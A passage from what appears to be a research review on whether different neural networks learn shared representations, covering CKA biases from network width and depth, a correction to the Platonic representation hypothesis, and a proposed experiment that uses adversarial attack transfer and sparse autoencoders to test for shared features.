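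Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, though the study could not rule out a moderate effect. Hwang and colleagues found that architecture strongly affects attack transfer. The two findings are compatible because a network's architecture can change how the network responds to small pixel changes without changing which objects it groups together.

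The analysis also covered earlier layers, and mean universality fell from 0.377 near the input to 0.349 halfway through and 0.243 near the end. The higher score in the middle than near the end would seem to help mid-layer attacks, but the reported controls with untrained networks used only the layer before the output. Some of the agreement in the middle could therefore come from the networks processing the same pictures in similar ways, regardless of what they had learned.

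### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In their Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. In terms of the four versions, this is a claim about relations between inputs. A language model and an image network don't share an input format, but a researcher can give the image network a set of photographs and the language model their captions, then check whether both represent the same items as similar.

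Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Their first concern was width. If two unrelated representations each have d units that vary independently and equally, linear CKA on n inputs will be about

(d/n) / (1 + d/n).

The standard comparison uses 1,024 image–text pairs, and d/n ranges from 0.19 to 8. By this formula, unrelated networks would score about 0.16 at the low end and 0.89 at the high end. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the effect is smaller, but wider networks still tend to score higher. Width barely affects neighbor overlap. With 10 neighbors per item and 1,024 items, two unrelated networks of any width would share about 1% of their neighbors.

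Depth causes a similar bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their images and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they set any score that chance could easily produce to zero and rescaled the rest. The table shows how strongly each measure of similarity to vision models rose with the language model's capability across 204 pairs.

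| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Among more capable models, representations increasingly place the same items near each other, but the distances between those neighbors differ, and there is little evidence that the models arrange the whole set of items alike. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis. It is weaker because two networks with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbors, but the reverse doesn't follow.

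A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, and failing to find overall convergence doesn't prove there is none. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows up by testing relations and distances separately, both among neighbors and across the whole dataset. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) casts more doubt on convergence, suggesting that some of the original alignment reflected chance correlations rather than a shared representation of the world.

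Even the surviving finding, that different networks agree on which items are neighbors, is weak evidence about attacks. A language model that reads captions has no sensitivity to pixels but can still have the same neighbors as an image network.

### What attack transfer adds

Most of the methods above only record how networks respond to existing inputs. A transferred attack is an intervention, like the inverted images that Nanda and colleagues used, so it can separate features that nearly always occur together in photographs.

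An attack can also explore directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. Mahner and colleagues note that features varying little across their photographs contribute little to the similarities they analyze, as with linear CKA, but a network may still be very sensitive to those features.

Balogh and Jelasity's robust and standard networks were interchangeable on ordinary inputs but not on adversarial ones. Attacks that transfer between networks can also provide positive evidence of shared features, which neighbor overlap cannot. For example, Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks on one network moved a second network's middle-layer activations toward the chosen class.

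An attack that transfers doesn't identify which feature, if any, the networks share. Gorton and Lewis's experiments suggest that an attack can disturb hundreds of features at once. The source network might be responding to a change in fur texture and the target network to a change in edge contrast, so the attack could transfer even if the networks had no features in common. Targeting a class narrows down the possible features, but still leaves more than one.

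The study of 162 models also suggests a control: computing feature disruption attacks on untrained networks and testing them on other untrained networks. If these attacks transferred as well as those between trained networks, much of the transfer would have to come from network design rather than learned features.

### Following one feature into another network

A more precise experiment would perturb a single interpretable feature in one network and trace the effect in another. The experiments described so far do only parts of this. Murphy and Brostow transferred directions for individual words, but added them to the hidden layers, bypassing the layers that detect the concept in the input. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses the smaller problem of carrying a feature's removal from one autoencoder to another trained from a different seed.

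The full experiment could work as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of network A and another on a middle layer of network B.
2. Use ordinary images to pair each feature i in A with the feature in B that responds most similarly. Keep only features that reappear when one retrains the autoencoders.
3. For a new image x, find a small perturbation δ that raises feature i in A and leaves A's other features alone, by maximizing

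   a_i(x + δ) − λ Σ_{j≠i} |a_j(x + δ) − a_j(x)|,

   where a_i is the strength of feature i and λ sets the penalty for side effects.
4. Feed x + δ to B and measure the change in every one of B's features.
5. Repeat the experiment from B to A.

The main result would be how much the paired feature in B rises compared with B's other features. If only the paired feature rises, and this happens in both directions for many images, the two networks very probably detect the same thing. If B's layer changes a lot but the paired feature doesn't stand out, the attack has transferred but hasn't shown that the networks share the feature. In the cat example, raising the ear feature in A would leave the tail feature in B unchanged.

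An autoencoder leaves part of each layer unexplained, and an attack might exploit that part, so the objective should also penalize changes there. Using slightly robust networks as sources, or requiring one perturbation to work on several copies of A, would reduce the risk that the attack exploits a peculiarity of one network. The experiment should also include perturbations of the same size aimed at unrelated features, because any disturbance to the image might increase the activation of B's paired feature.
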